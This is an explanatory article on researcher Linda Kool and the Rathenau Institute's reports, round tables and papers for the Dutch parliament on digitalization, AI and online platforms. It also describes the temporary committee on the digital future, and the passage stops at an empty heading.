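# Linda Kool's briefings to the Dutch House of Representatives on digitalization and AI

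## Who is Linda Kool, and how does her institute advise the House?

Linda Kool is a researcher who coordinates work on the digital society at the Rathenau Institute (Rathenau Instituut), a publicly funded body in The Hague that studies the social effects of science and technology and helps parliament assess them. The Dutch parliament consists of the directly elected House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, or the House) and the Senate (Eerste Kamer), which reviews bills the House has passed. Since 2021 the House has had a standing Digital Affairs committee, which a temporary committee on the digital future (2019–2020) had recommended. Kool's institute supplies members of the House with reports, short papers and speakers on digitalization and artificial intelligence (AI), and some of that work carries her name.

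### Career and posts

Linda Kool studied social science informatics in Amsterdam and followed a European programme on science, technology and society in Maastricht and Oslo, according to her Rathenau Institute staff page, *Linda Kool MSc MA*. She then worked at TNO, a large Dutch research organisation, on the social implications of new information technology, and joined the Rathenau Institute as a senior researcher in 2012. Her work there covers AI, robotics, virtual assistants, surveillance technology, satellites and quantum computing. She studies how such technologies change work, education, border control and government agencies, and how to use them responsibly when bias, privacy or autonomy is at stake.

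According to the same page, she also sits outside the institute on the digital transition committee of the Social and Economic Council (SER), the body through which employers, unions and independent experts advise the Dutch government. It also lists her as a member of an expert group on AI at UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture.

The staff page is undated and gives no terms for either of her outside seats. Her post as coordinator can be confirmed for 2025. In its latest annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the Rathenau Instituut calls her a research coordinator when quoting an opinion piece that she and her colleague Bo Hijstek published in the newspaper *Trouw* in January 2025. They wanted people to be able to record whether they agree to "live on" as a chatbot after death. She also co-wrote two of the institute's reports that year. The later one,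 *Signals for the Future* (Wals, Karstens and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 11 December 2025 and dealt with the work of the intelligence services. There is no similar evidence for the outside seats, so it is safer to describe them as posts she has held than as current ones.

In a self-evaluation covering 2017 to 2022, the Rathenau Instituut described a staff of about sixty, two thirds of them mainly doing research, in six teams, each led by a coordinator. The coordinators meet the director and the chief scientist every week to decide which projects to start and how to divide staff time. The responsible coordinator also plays an important part in drawing up and carrying out each project plan. An internal second reader, the chief scientist and the director all read the draft before a report comes out. As a coordinator, Kool therefore has a say in what her team studies and how, but readers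 cannot tell from her name in a list of five authors which pages or proposals are hers.

Kool is not the only coordinator at the institute who works on digital subjects, so she may have had no part in a given paper on digitalization. Mariëtte van Huijstee, also a coordinator, co-wrote the 2025 reports on digital autonomy, the power of large technology companies and safer design of online platforms.

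### The institute's task, money and independence

The Dutch government founded the institute in 1986, under another name, to carry out technology assessment. This means studying how a technology affects, or may affect, society early enough to inform decisions about it. In 1994 it took the name of Gerhart Rathenau, who had chaired an advisory group on the social effects of micro-electronics and had argued for such studies in 1980.

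The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), the ministerial decree that sets the institute's present task, requires it to contribute to public debate and political judgement on questions that arise from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects. The decree specifically names judgement in both chambers of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament. A second task, to increase understanding of how the science system works, has little bearing on Kool's field. Advising members is therefore part of the institute's task, and invitations from the House are routine for its staff.

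The institute has no legal personality. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) manages it and employs its staff, and the decree requires the academy to safeguard the independence of the institute's work. If the academy and the institute disagree about that independence, either board can take the dispute to the minister, who can appoint a mediator whose advice binds both. The minister appoints the institute's board members, but the board itself nominates them. The ministry introduced that nomination rule in 2009 to give the institute more control over its programme.

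The Rathenau Instituut gets most of its money from the state. Of its €7.14 million income in 2025, €6.02 million came from the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science through the academy. Projects for outside funders and staff secondments brought in another €1.10 million. The institute aims to keep such outside income to at most 20 per cent of its basic funding, and the share rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025. It accepts a commission only if the work fits its task and it is free to publish the results.

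Most of the institute's outside commissions between 2017 and 2022 nonetheless came from ministries, which the House has to scrutinise, and other public bodies, such as municipalities and the police. The external evaluation *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut, 2023) found that nobody in the institute's circle disputed its independence. That finding deserves some weight, but less than it first appears to. It draws on talks with partners, clients and users, and on a survey that the consultancy Berenschot carried out for the institute among 5,861 recipients of its newsletter, of whom 474 completed it. Newsletter readers are not the people most likely to criticise an organisation, and Berenschot also supplied the evaluators' secretariat.

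The institute's stated rule is that it supports political judgement and leaves the decision to politicians. Evaluators in 1999 already wanted it to stimulate discussion without taking a position itself, and gave their report a title that translates as "Not choosing, but clarifying", according to an earlier self-evaluation (Rathenau Instituut, 2006). The director, Eefje Cuppen, and a research coordinator, Rinie van Est, give the current version of the rule in *Op herontdekkingstocht* (Cuppen and van Est, 2026). They stress that the institute is not an advisory council, and they borrow four roles for scientists from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. A "pure scientist" sets out the state of knowledge without regard to policy, and a "science arbiter" answers policymakers' factual questions. An "issue advocate" uses expertise to narrow the options towards a preferred one, while an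 "honest broker" widens them by clarifying the choices and adding perspectives from society. Cuppen and van Est write that the institute often acts as an honest broker, which leaves the normative choices to politics.

The institute still recommends policies, and nothing in the decree forbids this. In *Signals for the Future*, Kool and her co-authors advised lawmakers to limit the intelligence services' use of new data sources and to clarify their oversight. In 2025 the institute also urged the House to support European protection for data about people's brain activity. Cuppen and van Est concede that their mandate has values built into it, above all that technology needs a democratic process in which many voices are heard early. The rule is best read as a division of labour. Researchers describe what is at stake, set out options and quite often say which safeguards they think necessary. Members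 weigh this advice against other considerations and vote.

### How the work reaches members

A House committee consists of members from different parties who follow one field of policy for the whole chamber. They question ministers, prepare debates and bills, and collect information. Standing committees continue from year to year, while temporary ones end when their work is done. Each committee has a clerk who runs its procedures. Committees also have staff called knowledge coordinators, who help members find and use research. A committee can list subjects it wants to understand better on a knowledge agenda. A member can press the government to act by proposing a motion, which is a statement or request that the full House votes on.

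The Rathenau Instituut explained its services to the House in a leaflet for members joining the Digital Affairs committee, and it made the same offer to all new members. Before a debate in one of its fields, it sends members a message to parliament (Bericht aan het parlement), a short paper that draws on earlier research. It takes part in round tables and in technical briefings, meetings at which experts or officials explain a report or a subject to members. Its researchers will also present findings to a single party's group, talk to one member about a portfolio, or help rapporteurs, the members who follow a subject on a committee's behalf.

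A committee can also ask for research directly, without a ministry as go-between or a formal motion, according to the leaflet. Its examples include a study of petitions and citizens' initiatives, and a study of digital monitoring at work, done for the social affairs committee in 2020.

In September 2025 the House requested a study from the institute directly, through its own procedure rather than through a ministry. The Digital Affairs committee wanted to know whether the recommendation algorithms of social media could play a part in election interference, and it proposed the study on 10 September. The Presidium, the House's governing board, put the proposal to the full chamber on 24 September, and the House agreed six days later without a recorded debate (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen*, 2025). The institute sent its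 first findings after the October election.

Kool was also one of five main authors of *De prijs van gratis internet* ("The price of free internet"), a 144-page report published in June 2025. The Digital Affairs committee had asked how companies track people online and how this affects public values, the institute's term for things such as privacy, autonomy and fairness that digitalization can put under pressure. After the report came out, the House asked the government for a response, which arrived six months later in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The state secretary began the letter by crediting the Rathenau Institute with answering the committee's questions. Kool's connection to the exchange appears only in the report's list of authors.

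The institute provides insight to both chambers "upon request and on our own initiative", according to the Rathenau Instituut's *About us*. Two part-time parliamentary liaisons follow the House's agenda, and the institute holds a weekly meeting on press and politics to look for moments when a contribution would be useful. It also talks regularly with the committees' knowledge coordinators. It tries to reserve about a fifth of its plannable staff time for outside requests and current events.

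Some of the institute's contact with the House is private. On 2 April 2025 the House's research service held a closed breakfast session on AI, an idea from the Digital Affairs committee's knowledge agenda. The session covered what members need to understand about AI to weigh values properly in a given field. The institute led the part on AI in education, for members of the digital and education committees. Barbara Kathmann, a member for GroenLinks-PvdA, thanked the experts on LinkedIn afterwards. In its own account, the Rathenau Instituut does not name the colleagues who led the session.

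### Round tables and their records

An individual researcher is most visible at a round table. The House explains the procedure to guests in its *Handreiking voor genodigden rondetafelgesprek*. The committee's clerk can invite anyone a member nominates who has a connection to the subject, such as professors, administrators, people with practical experience or people whom a bill will affect. The committee decides beforehand how long the meeting will last, how many guests may come and who they might be. Guests can send in their views in advance, and organisations often do so in a position paper, a short text that helps members prepare their questions. At the meeting, each guest briefly explains their view, members ask questions, and guests may answer or add to one another.

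An invitation therefore shows that someone in the House wanted to hear the guest, not that the committee agreed with what the guest said. A round table does not end in a decision on the guests' proposals.

Round tables are public in principle, but the House tells guests that, unlike many other meetings, they produce no written report. It has still published reports of some of them. Where it did not, Kool could have spoken for several minutes and answered questions from half a dozen parties without any of her words appearing in the parliamentary papers.

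In such a case, only indirect evidence remains. An agenda or guest list shows whom the committee expected, but a colleague may have come instead. A position paper shows what the institute wanted to tell members, but not what its speaker said under questioning, and it may carry only the institute's name. The institute's own news items and photographs can confirm who attended. Van Huijstee's part in a 2025 round table on digital sovereignty, for example, is known from a photograph in the annual report that shows her at the table and names her in the caption.

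According to EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, the institute's researchers often meet policymakers to bring findings to their attention. Private talks of this kind with a party or a single member seldom produce a public document. Any list of Kool's contacts with the House is therefore a minimum, and it leans towards formal occasions and those the institute chose to publicise. A gap in the list is only weak evidence that she was absent, and a paper signed by the institute does not show that she was present.

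## What is on record of Kool's own appearances, and what did the institute tell members?

Transcripts show Linda Kool attending only one meeting in parliament, which was held in the Senate, not the House. On 18 May 2021 the Senate's working group on AI met behind closed doors to discuss how government bodies use algorithms in their decisions and how senators could keep this under control. The chair, Jeroen Recourt of the Labour Party (PvdA), welcomed three outside experts and three researchers from the Rathenau Institute: Jurriën Hamer, Roos de Jong and Linda Kool.

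The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021) contains no remarks by Kool. Recourt wanted to hear the outside experts first and then discuss the next steps with the institute's researchers. The transcript ends at the break before that discussion.

### What the Senate wanted from the institute

Recourt said the three researchers were not normally "our colleagues" but were for this project. They had come as partners of the working group, not as witnesses. The group had eight members from eight parties and was preparing expert meetings on the Senate's role in checking and shaping algorithmic decisions by government. The Senate's justice and security committee held these meetings on 5, 12 and 26 October 2021. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2021), the institute helped the working group prepare them and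 wrote a note for senators on the subject. The Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst Kunstmatige intelligentie/AI (deel 1 van 3)* (2021) shows that the note was on the agenda of the opening meeting.

The experts in May had read the note. Frank van Harmelen, professor of AI at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, thought it excellent and quoted its definition of self-learning systems, which find connections in large amounts of data and use them to calculate a probability. But he thought its title, like those of other Dutch reports, drew attention to algorithms when the problem usually lies in the data. He used the note's example of software that screens job applications. If an employer trains it on past hiring decisions that favoured men, it will keep favouring them. Deleting the sensitive data does not solve this. When one of his students removed applicants' sex from a dataset, the program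 started selecting on the last letter of their first names, because so many women's names end in "a".

Albert Meijer, professor of public management in Utrecht, told Eerste Kamer members to regulate what organisations do with an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. In his comparison of two similar crime-prediction systems, police in Amsterdam had more room to depart from the system's advice than police in Berlin. Inspecting the code would not reveal that difference, because it lies in the organisation.

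Mariette Lokin, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, raised a sharper objection in October. The institute had written in its note that the translation of laws into software had been left entirely to IT specialists. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst Kunstmatige intelligentie/AI (deel 2 van 3)* (2021), Lokin thought this was only partly true, since IT staff often know too little law to do it alone and work with others. Yet she conceded that the work had lacked a structured method. Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar who had also worked for the tax authority, had told the working group in May that officials and developers turn laws into code without knowing whether they still follow the legislature's intention. The note probably overstated how isolated the programmers are, but its concern about lost control still holds.

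No one from the institute was among the guests at that second October meeting.

### Who spoke for the institute in the House

Web searches have turned up no House invitation list that names Kool. Round tables leave few records, so she may still have spoken at one. The next section covers a closed meeting on 8 July 2019 as part of the temporary committee's history.

The available lists show colleagues in that role. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitalisering in het hoger onderwijs* (2019), the list for a round table on digitalization in higher education, includes Bart Karstens of the institute's digital society programme. Mariëtte van Huijstee was the institute's guest on the lists for two more recent round tables, the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025) and *Sociale media en inmenging* (2026). She leads the team that studies online platforms, so the institute seems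 to send whoever knows the subject best. Four or five meetings are too few to show how often the institute would have sent Kool.

Members can also draw on the institute's research at hearings where nobody from the institute speaks. In September 2015 the social affairs committee held a hearing on technology and jobs, and it had asked the institute to do the groundwork. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een hoorzitting* (2015) lists fifteen guests, none of them from the institute. Pieter Heerma, a Christian Democrat (CDA) member, used the institute's report to ask two of the guests whether jobs in the middle of the labour market would disappear.

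### The digitalization strategy, September 2018

In 2018 the cabinet published a national digitalization strategy, and the House's committee on economic affairs and climate held a round table about it on 13 September. The Rathenau Instituut's written contribution, *Digitaliseringsstrategie in de praktijk* (2018), is unsigned, and it is not known who spoke for the institute that day. Kool is the first author of two of the three works cited in the contribution: *Opwaarderen* (2017), on protecting public values in the digital society, and a report on the digital transition that was still in preparation.

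The paper started from *Opwaarderen*, in which Kool and her co-authors had concluded that the parties involved were not ready to protect public values, and that the Netherlands needed stronger governance of digitalization, including a single cabinet-wide view of its ethical and social questions. The institute was therefore glad that a cabinet-wide strategy now existed. It then compared the cabinet's progress on three of the strategy's priorities. On the resilience of citizens and businesses, the cabinet had concrete measures, such as bills and knowledge centres for digital security. On fundamental rights and ethics, and on the digital economy, it was mainly paying for research and had not yet named any measures.

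The institute also found that, on ethical and social questions, the strategy mostly reacted to incidents such as the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, and the alleged Russian interference in the American presidential election. Subjects that had not caused a scandal had hardly reached the policy agenda. These included virtual and augmented reality, possible effects of digital technology on health, and above all facial recognition, which was spreading quickly and raised urgent questions about anonymity and privacy.

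It recommended what it called value-driven innovation, considering public values while people are still designing a technology rather than after it has caused trouble. For the cabinet, this meant an agenda and a plan of activities covering all ministries, regular monitoring of digital trends, and a view on how to involve the public. Companies could assess the ethical effects of a product early enough to change its design. They already had duties to protect human rights under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and trade associations could turn these into codes of conduct.

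The institute saw some progress on the law. In late 2017 the European Court of Justice had clarified what responsibilities a platform like Uber has for taxi services, but the responsibilities of social media platforms for news were still unclear. Several regulators had received new powers or money, and the institute wanted the cabinet to keep investing in them and to check whether the new powers were enough.

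The institute's criticism of the strategy was more specific than its proposals. It faulted the cabinet for exploring when it should have been deciding, but most of what the institute asked for was also preparatory: an agenda, a plan, monitoring and public dialogue. It did not tell members what rule they might adopt on facial recognition, its most pressing example.

### Social media platforms, February 2022

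By 2022 the House had a Digital Affairs committee, which held a round table on social media platforms on 10 February. According to the Commissariaat voor de Media (2022), the Dutch media regulator, the committee wanted to know whether harmful mechanisms are built into the platforms, deliberately or not, and what part they play in social unrest, polarization and radicalization. This time there is a verbatim report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2022). Van Huijstee spoke for the institute, as did guests from the regulator and from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, for theirs. Six members attended. The committee was due to hear Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents, later that afternoon, and the platforms themselves the next day.

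The institute's paper was again unsigned. It drew on *Online ontspoord* ("Derailed online"), a 2021 report that identified eighteen online mechanisms that can encourage or amplify harmful behaviour. The Rathenau Instituut's *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake de rol van social mediaplatformen* (2022) singled out three:

- Syndication: platforms make it easy for like-minded people to form groups. This helps patients with the same illness find one another, but it can also make harmful behaviour seem normal and gather enough people to act on it.
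- The attention economy: platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, which keeps the service free. Sensational and extreme posts attract more attention, so they earn more.
- Amplification: anyone can reach an audience without passing an editor, but nobody checks the facts either, and the platform's algorithms decide which posts spread widely.

The institute used amplification to distinguish freedom of speech from "freedom of reach". A platform can leave a post online and still decide whether ten people see it or a million. The institute regarded this as a power over public opinion that outsiders cannot inspect, because platforms treat their recommendation algorithms as trade secrets.

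It was more careful about the committee's main question, writing that there was little scientific evidence that social media cause polarization or radicalization, partly because the platforms did not give researchers the data they needed. It therefore put much of its hope in the Digital Services Act, a proposed European law on online platforms that was still being negotiated. The largest platforms would have to regularly assess and reduce the risks of their services, and give researchers access to data under certain conditions. Redesigning the online environment also required European cooperation, but the Dutch government could clarify norms for online behaviour, help victims and improve its own ability to adapt without waiting for the EU.

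Lisa van Ginneken, of the liberal party D66, had read the institute's reports and asked Van Huijstee how a platform could produce less hate and disinformation and still be pleasant to use. Van Huijstee said she had not thought about other business models for commercial platforms. A non-profit platform would lack the advertisers' perverse incentive, she said, but that would not be enough. Telegram did not depend on advertising or recommendation algorithms, and people still used it to trade weapons and share nude pictures. "We do not have the answer yet," she said. Van Ginneken mentioned the report's idea of limiting the size of groups and asked for similar ideas. Van Huijstee did not have the list at hand and offered to send it. She named recommendation algorithms as a clear target for regulation, since platforms that earn money from them would not change them voluntarily.

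Austin, the guest from Bits of Freedom, suggested more designs. A platform could separate the hosting of accounts from the services on top, so that users could choose someone else's recommendation algorithm. It could also change which reactions people can give with one click, or show the comments before the recommended videos. She said nobody outside the companies could test whether such changes would improve debate. In its written contribution, Bits of Freedom (2022) took a firmer line than the institute, arguing that every measure to repair public debate had to tackle either the dominance of the large platforms or their business model. Eringa, for the media regulator, agreed that platforms should have to show what they do about risks, but she put more weight on teaching people to use media critically, which she thought no supervision could match.

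Wybren van Haga, who led his own small group in the House, objected to the premise. He said that what people call disinformation is often just a scientific or political dispute, and asked what it would do to democracy if private companies decided which was which. Van Huijstee replied that deciding which posts may stay up is tricky whoever does it, and that neither the platforms nor the state should have sole responsibility. Van Haga's objection still partly applies to the institute's focus on reach, because someone has to decide what the algorithm should favour. But a limit on group size, or on how far any post can spread, would apply regardless of content.

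Four years later the institute was still careful about cause and effect. Its study of recommendation algorithms and elections, which the House requested in 2025, examines how platforms can make a candidate or message more visible. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Position paper ten behoeve van het rondetafelgesprek Sociale media en inmenging* (2026), the study does not try to measure the effect on election results.

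### Artificial intelligence, May 2022

In spring 2022 the Digital Affairs committee was working on AI as a theme for its knowledge agenda (Tweede Kamer, *Verzoek inzake de kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie’*, 2022). It invited written input from several organisations, including the Dutch AI Coalition and the Rathenau Institute. Van der Klauw and den Bruinen (2022) replied for the coalition in *Inbreng AI visie Nederlandse AI Coalitie t.b.v. Tweede Kamer Commissie*, and the institute replied on 12 May. AI is one of Kool's subjects, but the institute's paper is unsigned, so it cannot be credited to her.

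The committee's opening question concerned a report on AI by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term issues. Given its recommendations, what should be the committee's top three points for attention? The Rathenau Instituut's *Versterking kennispositie AI commissie Digitale Zaken* (2022) did not rank three points. It considered the committee's existing six themes a good basis and recommended a way of working, which comes down to this:

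- Judge AI by its concrete uses. Only then does it become clear whose interests are at stake, who might win or lose, and what the political choice is.
- Put new technologies on the agenda in time, such as immersive technology, satellite communication and 6G.
- Coordinate with other committees, because questions about data sharing, data protection and security recur in every sector.

This reflected a broad view of AI. A smart thermostat, for example, collects data on when people are at home, an algorithm analyses the data, and the device turns on the heating. A committee that looked only at the algorithm would miss the sensors and the data. Van Harmelen made a similar complaint about the institute's note to the Senate.

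The other question was where the law on AI had gaps or unwanted overlap. The institute thought this hard to answer in general, again because it depends on the use, but it gave examples of overlap. Political microtargeting, in which parties send different messages to small groups of voters, falls under privacy, electoral, media, consumer and competition law. Three Dutch regulators were already involved with algorithms in the electricity market. Existing law, including the law on personal data and on public administration, applied to AI, although the many ethical codes of the previous five years might suggest a legal vacuum. New European laws, among them the AI Act, would partly overlap with existing ones. The institute wanted the cabinet to analyse where the gaps were, and the committee to question the cabinet about the result.

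The committee asked about gaps and received a method for finding them. Johan Wolswinkel, professor of administrative law in Tilburg, had been more specific seven months earlier. He told the Eerste Kamer committee that the General Administrative Law Act, the basic Dutch law on how public bodies must act, had rules on electronic messages but none on automated decisions. Courts could fall back on general principles of good administration, but he thought lawmakers should not leave the matter to the courts. He suggested giving citizens the right to know when a computer has helped decide their case and requiring public bodies to assess an algorithm before using it.

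The Rathenau Instituut was most concrete about supervision. The new European laws created tasks that no Dutch regulator yet had, and the coalition agreement promised a supervisor for algorithms without settling how it would work with the other regulators. The institute advised the committee to keep checking how the Netherlands organised supervision after the laws had passed. It took no position on whether there should be a separate supervisor. Meijer had told the Senate's working group that he would rather see the existing inspectorates for education, health care and justice build up the expertise themselves.

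## Did Kool inform the temporary committee on the digital future?

Kool's research informed the temporary committee, but no published document shows that she spoke to it. The committee borrowed part of its report's layout from *Opwaarderen*, the 2017 study on which she is first author. In July 2019, it also met behind closed doors with researchers from her institute, whose names it did not publish. Four of her colleagues wrote the study it commissioned from the institute.

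### How the committee came about

The plan for the committee came from members of the House. On 20 February 2019 the Presidium asked four of them to work out what a committee on digitalization could cover: Kathalijne Buitenweg (GroenLinks), Chris van Dam (CDA), Kees Verhoeven (D66) and Jan Middendorp (VVD). Their research proposal, *Parlementair Onderzoek Digitale Toekomst* (Buitenweg, Van Dam et al., 2019), described the House as having too little grip and knowledge and being "in a sense powerless". On 4 June the House unanimously adopted a motion by Verhoeven and others for a temporary research committee. It set up the committee on 2 July with seven members from seven parties, who chose Buitenweg as chair the next day.

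In May 2019, shortly before the vote on Verhoeven's motion, the institute had sent members a message to parliament about weak democratic control of digitalization. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* has no named author. It made four points:

- Be careful with opening up public data. Large technology companies are best placed to profit from them, as Google Maps does from free public transport and traffic data.
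- Regulate on the basis of public values. Companies and public bodies had written many ethical codes, but nobody could enforce these and no democratic process had produced them.
- Strengthen the regulators and their cooperation. Four of them had to enforce a single European directive on payment services.
- Help citizens acquire the skills to use digital technology, protect themselves against its risks and take part in decisions about it.

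The motion does not appear to have been a response to this message. The four members had been at work since February, and the Presidium had already discussed their proposal on 24 April. The institute asked the House to monitor matters such as regulators' powers and the Dutch position in European negotiations, but did not ask for a new committee.

An earlier paper, which the institute wrote for the House's round table on the digitalization strategy and which drew on Kool's work, is more likely to have had an influence. Buitenweg and three colleagues cited guests' contributions to the round table as evidence that companies, scientists and civil society wanted more direction from politicians. They did not single out the institute among the guests.

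Before the committee existed, they had also provisionally chosen the institute for a comparison with other parliaments. Radboud University and Utrecht University, which did the rest of the commissioned research, had to win tenders.

### What the committee concluded

The committee's main question was how House members could strengthen their knowledge of digitalization and get a better grip on its wanted and unwanted effects. Buitenweg later told the House that some outsiders had hoped for a full political agenda on digital policy, but the committee kept to how the House organises its work.

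The House's temporary committee published its report, *Update vereist* ("Update required"), in May 2020. Its main complaint was that the House's handling of digitalization was fragmented. Most House committees follow one ministry, and for each of them digitalization is a small part of a large field. On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent the House three coordinated letters on AI, but three committees dealt with them separately, with different spokespeople.

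The committee feared that where in the House a subject is handled determines which risks members see. Utrecht University's case studies gave some support for this. Economic affairs spokespeople dominated the debate on 5G, while health spokespeople were much less involved. When the House discussed cameras that read number plates, the parties argued about how long to keep the records but did not discuss whether the technology was desirable at all.

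The committee made five recommendations:

1. Set up a standing committee for Digital Affairs after the next election.
2. Have it draw up a knowledge agenda on digitalization every year.
3. Let the other committees draw on its knowledge and staff.
4. Make sure that laws and supervision leave no gaps, partly by having the regulators report to the House regularly and together.
5. Get information about European proposals, and the Dutch position on them, at an early stage.

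### Did she speak to the committee?

If Kool did speak to the committee, the most likely occasion was Monday 8 July 2019, less than a week after its creation. That day, members held private introductory talks with researchers from the Rathenau Institute and academics from the Digital Society programme of the Dutch universities' association. The Tweede Kamer report lists the organisations but not the individuals. Kool was an obvious person to send, as first author of the institute's broad studies of digitalization in 2017 and 2018, but so were Rinie van Est, who co-wrote the 2017 study, and Ira van Keulen, who later co-wrote the comparison of parliaments. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that Kool spoke to the committee directly.

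The institute returned on 9 March 2020 to present that comparison and discuss it with the committee. The presenters are again unnamed, though this time the comparison's four authors are the more natural guess.

Kool did not speak for the institute at the committee's public round tables. The committee held six between September 2019 and March 2020, and guests included the data protection authority, the national ombudsman, the city of Amsterdam and the trade union FNV. The committee does not list the institute as a guest at any of them. The House published reports of all six, so her absence from the record is stronger evidence that she did not speak than it would be for meetings without published reports. The institute may have been left out because it was already working for the committee and had spoken to it in private, but the committee gave no reason.

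### *Opwaarderen* and its seven values

The written evidence is firmer. The committee's bibliography includes *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading"), by Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Van Est. Their argument was that digitalization puts more under pressure than privacy and security, the two concerns that usually got attention. They distinguished seven public values. The Rathenau Instituut repeated them in its message of May 2019, with the questions that belong to each:

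| Public value | Examples of what is at stake |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Data protection, surveillance, use of data for a new purpose |
| Autonomy | Freedom of choice, manipulation through disinformation or microtargeting, paternalism |
| Security | Information security, identity fraud, physical safety |
| Control over technology | Insight into algorithms, responsibility, predictability |
| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, loss of skills, unemployment |
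| Fairness | Discrimination, exclusion, stigmatisation |
| Power relations | Unfair competition, exploitation, the position of consumers and companies towards platforms |

One application can affect several values. The committee described recruitment software at Amazon that, like the hiring software discussed in the Senate, had learned to rank women at the bottom. In the institute's terms, this is a problem of fairness, and also of control over technology if nobody can work out why the software ranks people as it does.

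The committee did not use the list, though it would have suited their concern about members overlooking values. Their report often mentions public values but never sets out the seven. A footnote to its statement that technology affects the values of individual life, society and democracy cites a factsheet by Liesbet van Zoonen, a professor in Rotterdam. In the debate on the report, the GroenLinks member Laura Bromet named equal treatment, autonomy, human dignity and privacy as crucial values. All four are in the institute's table, but they are also common in human rights law, so her naming them does not show that she took them from the table.

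The committee did borrow a way of organising the subject. The longest part of its opening chapter describes how technology enters the physical, biological and socio-cultural domains, and a footnote credits this division to *Opwaarderen*. The physical domain covers smart homes and street sensors. The biological domain covers DNA, face recognition and techniques for steering behaviour, and the socio-cultural domain covers social media, virtual reality and platforms such as Uber. The committee cited "Kool et al., 2017" only once in the running text, for a passage on how mapping human DNA led to techniques for changing it.

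This borrowing is real but limited. The chapter's overall scheme, in which systems improve, spread through society and turn more of life into data, comes from the British author Jamie Susskind. The borrowed pages describe the problem, and none of the five recommendations depends on dividing technology into three domains.

### The study of other parliaments

The institute's largest contribution was the comparison in *Meer grip op digitalisering* ("More grip on digitalization") by De Jong, Van Keulen and colleagues (2020). Kool is not among its four authors, but its introduction cites her work for a list of technologies that politicians need to understand and for the idea that shaping the digital transition is a task for society.

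They began with a quick scan of ten parliaments: Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used documents and questions sent through two international parliamentary networks. With the committee, they then picked five countries whose methods looked most useful for the Netherlands, and interviewed members and staff. They travelled to Berlin and London, and telephoned people in Washington, Copenhagen and Oslo.

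The interviews were meant to show how each method worked in practice, but each method had only one or two. De Jong and colleagues defined impact as the effects that the members and staff involved perceived, and warned that it is notoriously hard to demonstrate. American congressional staff were reluctant to talk to foreign researchers. The Danish example was a parliamentary working group on the United Nations' sustainable development goals rather than on digitalization, chosen because it coordinated work across committees. The study is therefore more useful as a catalogue of options than as a test of which one works.

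The options differed a good deal. British committees hold inquiries, which are thoroughly prepared series of hearings that end in a joint report. The government must respond within 60 days. In Norway, six members from five parties run an informal technology group that invites all their colleagues to a session five times a year. The German parliament has its own technology assessment office, and members from all parties supervise its projects.

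De Jong and her co-authors also distinguished questions about a single field from those that affect every field. Whether the rules for digital health care still work, for example, is a matter for the health committee. They thought a research committee or a standing committee on digitalization would be most suitable for questions about privacy, power or gaps in supervision, which affect every field. They left the choice to the House, in keeping with the institute's rule of independence.

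### From the study to the recommendations

The first recommendation, a standing committee, was thus one of the study's options. The third was also similar to a proposal in the study. De Jong and her colleagues had suggested a knowledge coordinator for digitalization, and the temporary committee wanted one on the new committee's staff who could also help other committees. De Jong and her colleagues had also called extra support indispensable whatever the House chose. The temporary committee did not go as far. When asked about more staff for the party groups, Buitenweg replied that it had taken no position and that the new committee need not mean more work.

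The other three recommendations can be traced more clearly to other sources. House committees had been drawing up knowledge agendas since a reform in 2017. The temporary committee recommended a new one on digitalization and suggested consulting the Rathenau Institute, among others, about it. Municipalities and provinces had complained at the round tables about a patchwork of laws. The recommendation on Europe drew heavily on a visit to Brussels in December 2019. The institute had also asked for better cooperation between regulators and attention to European negotiations in its message of May 2019, but the committee did not cite the message on either point.

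The study included a warning about standing committees. Germany was the only one of the five countries with a standing committee devoted solely to digitalization, and that committee was not doing well. Although its set of tasks was ideal on paper, it almost never took the lead on important documents or bills, not even on the national digital strategy. Other German committees each mirror one ministry and get its bills, while this one dealt with four ministries. It mainly informed its own members, who then briefed colleagues in their parties.

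The temporary committee described the German problem in its report and proposed to give the Dutch committee the same place in the House as any other standing committee, with one minister or state secretary as its main counterpart. If the cabinet divided responsibility for digitalization among several of them, the House would choose one. Members of the home affairs committee asked whether the German problem could still occur in the Netherlands. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), the temporary committee believed this arrangement could prevent it.

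That answer was too confident. A main counterpart gives a committee someone to question and some bills of its own, but not the lead on bills from other ministries, which the German committee lacked. Three members of the Dutch cabinet called themselves coordinators of digital policy at the time, so a Dutch committee risked having the same problem.

De Jong and her colleagues also advised the House to study how well its committee for European Affairs worked before setting up something similar for digitalization. That committee had a similar task, alerting other committees to European developments, but they had not studied its effectiveness themselves. The temporary committee used European Affairs as a precedent, arguing that finance and European policy had committees for their broader questions and digitalization did not. But its account of its own research mentions no evaluation of the European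 Affairs committee, so it appears not to have done one.

### The debate and the vote

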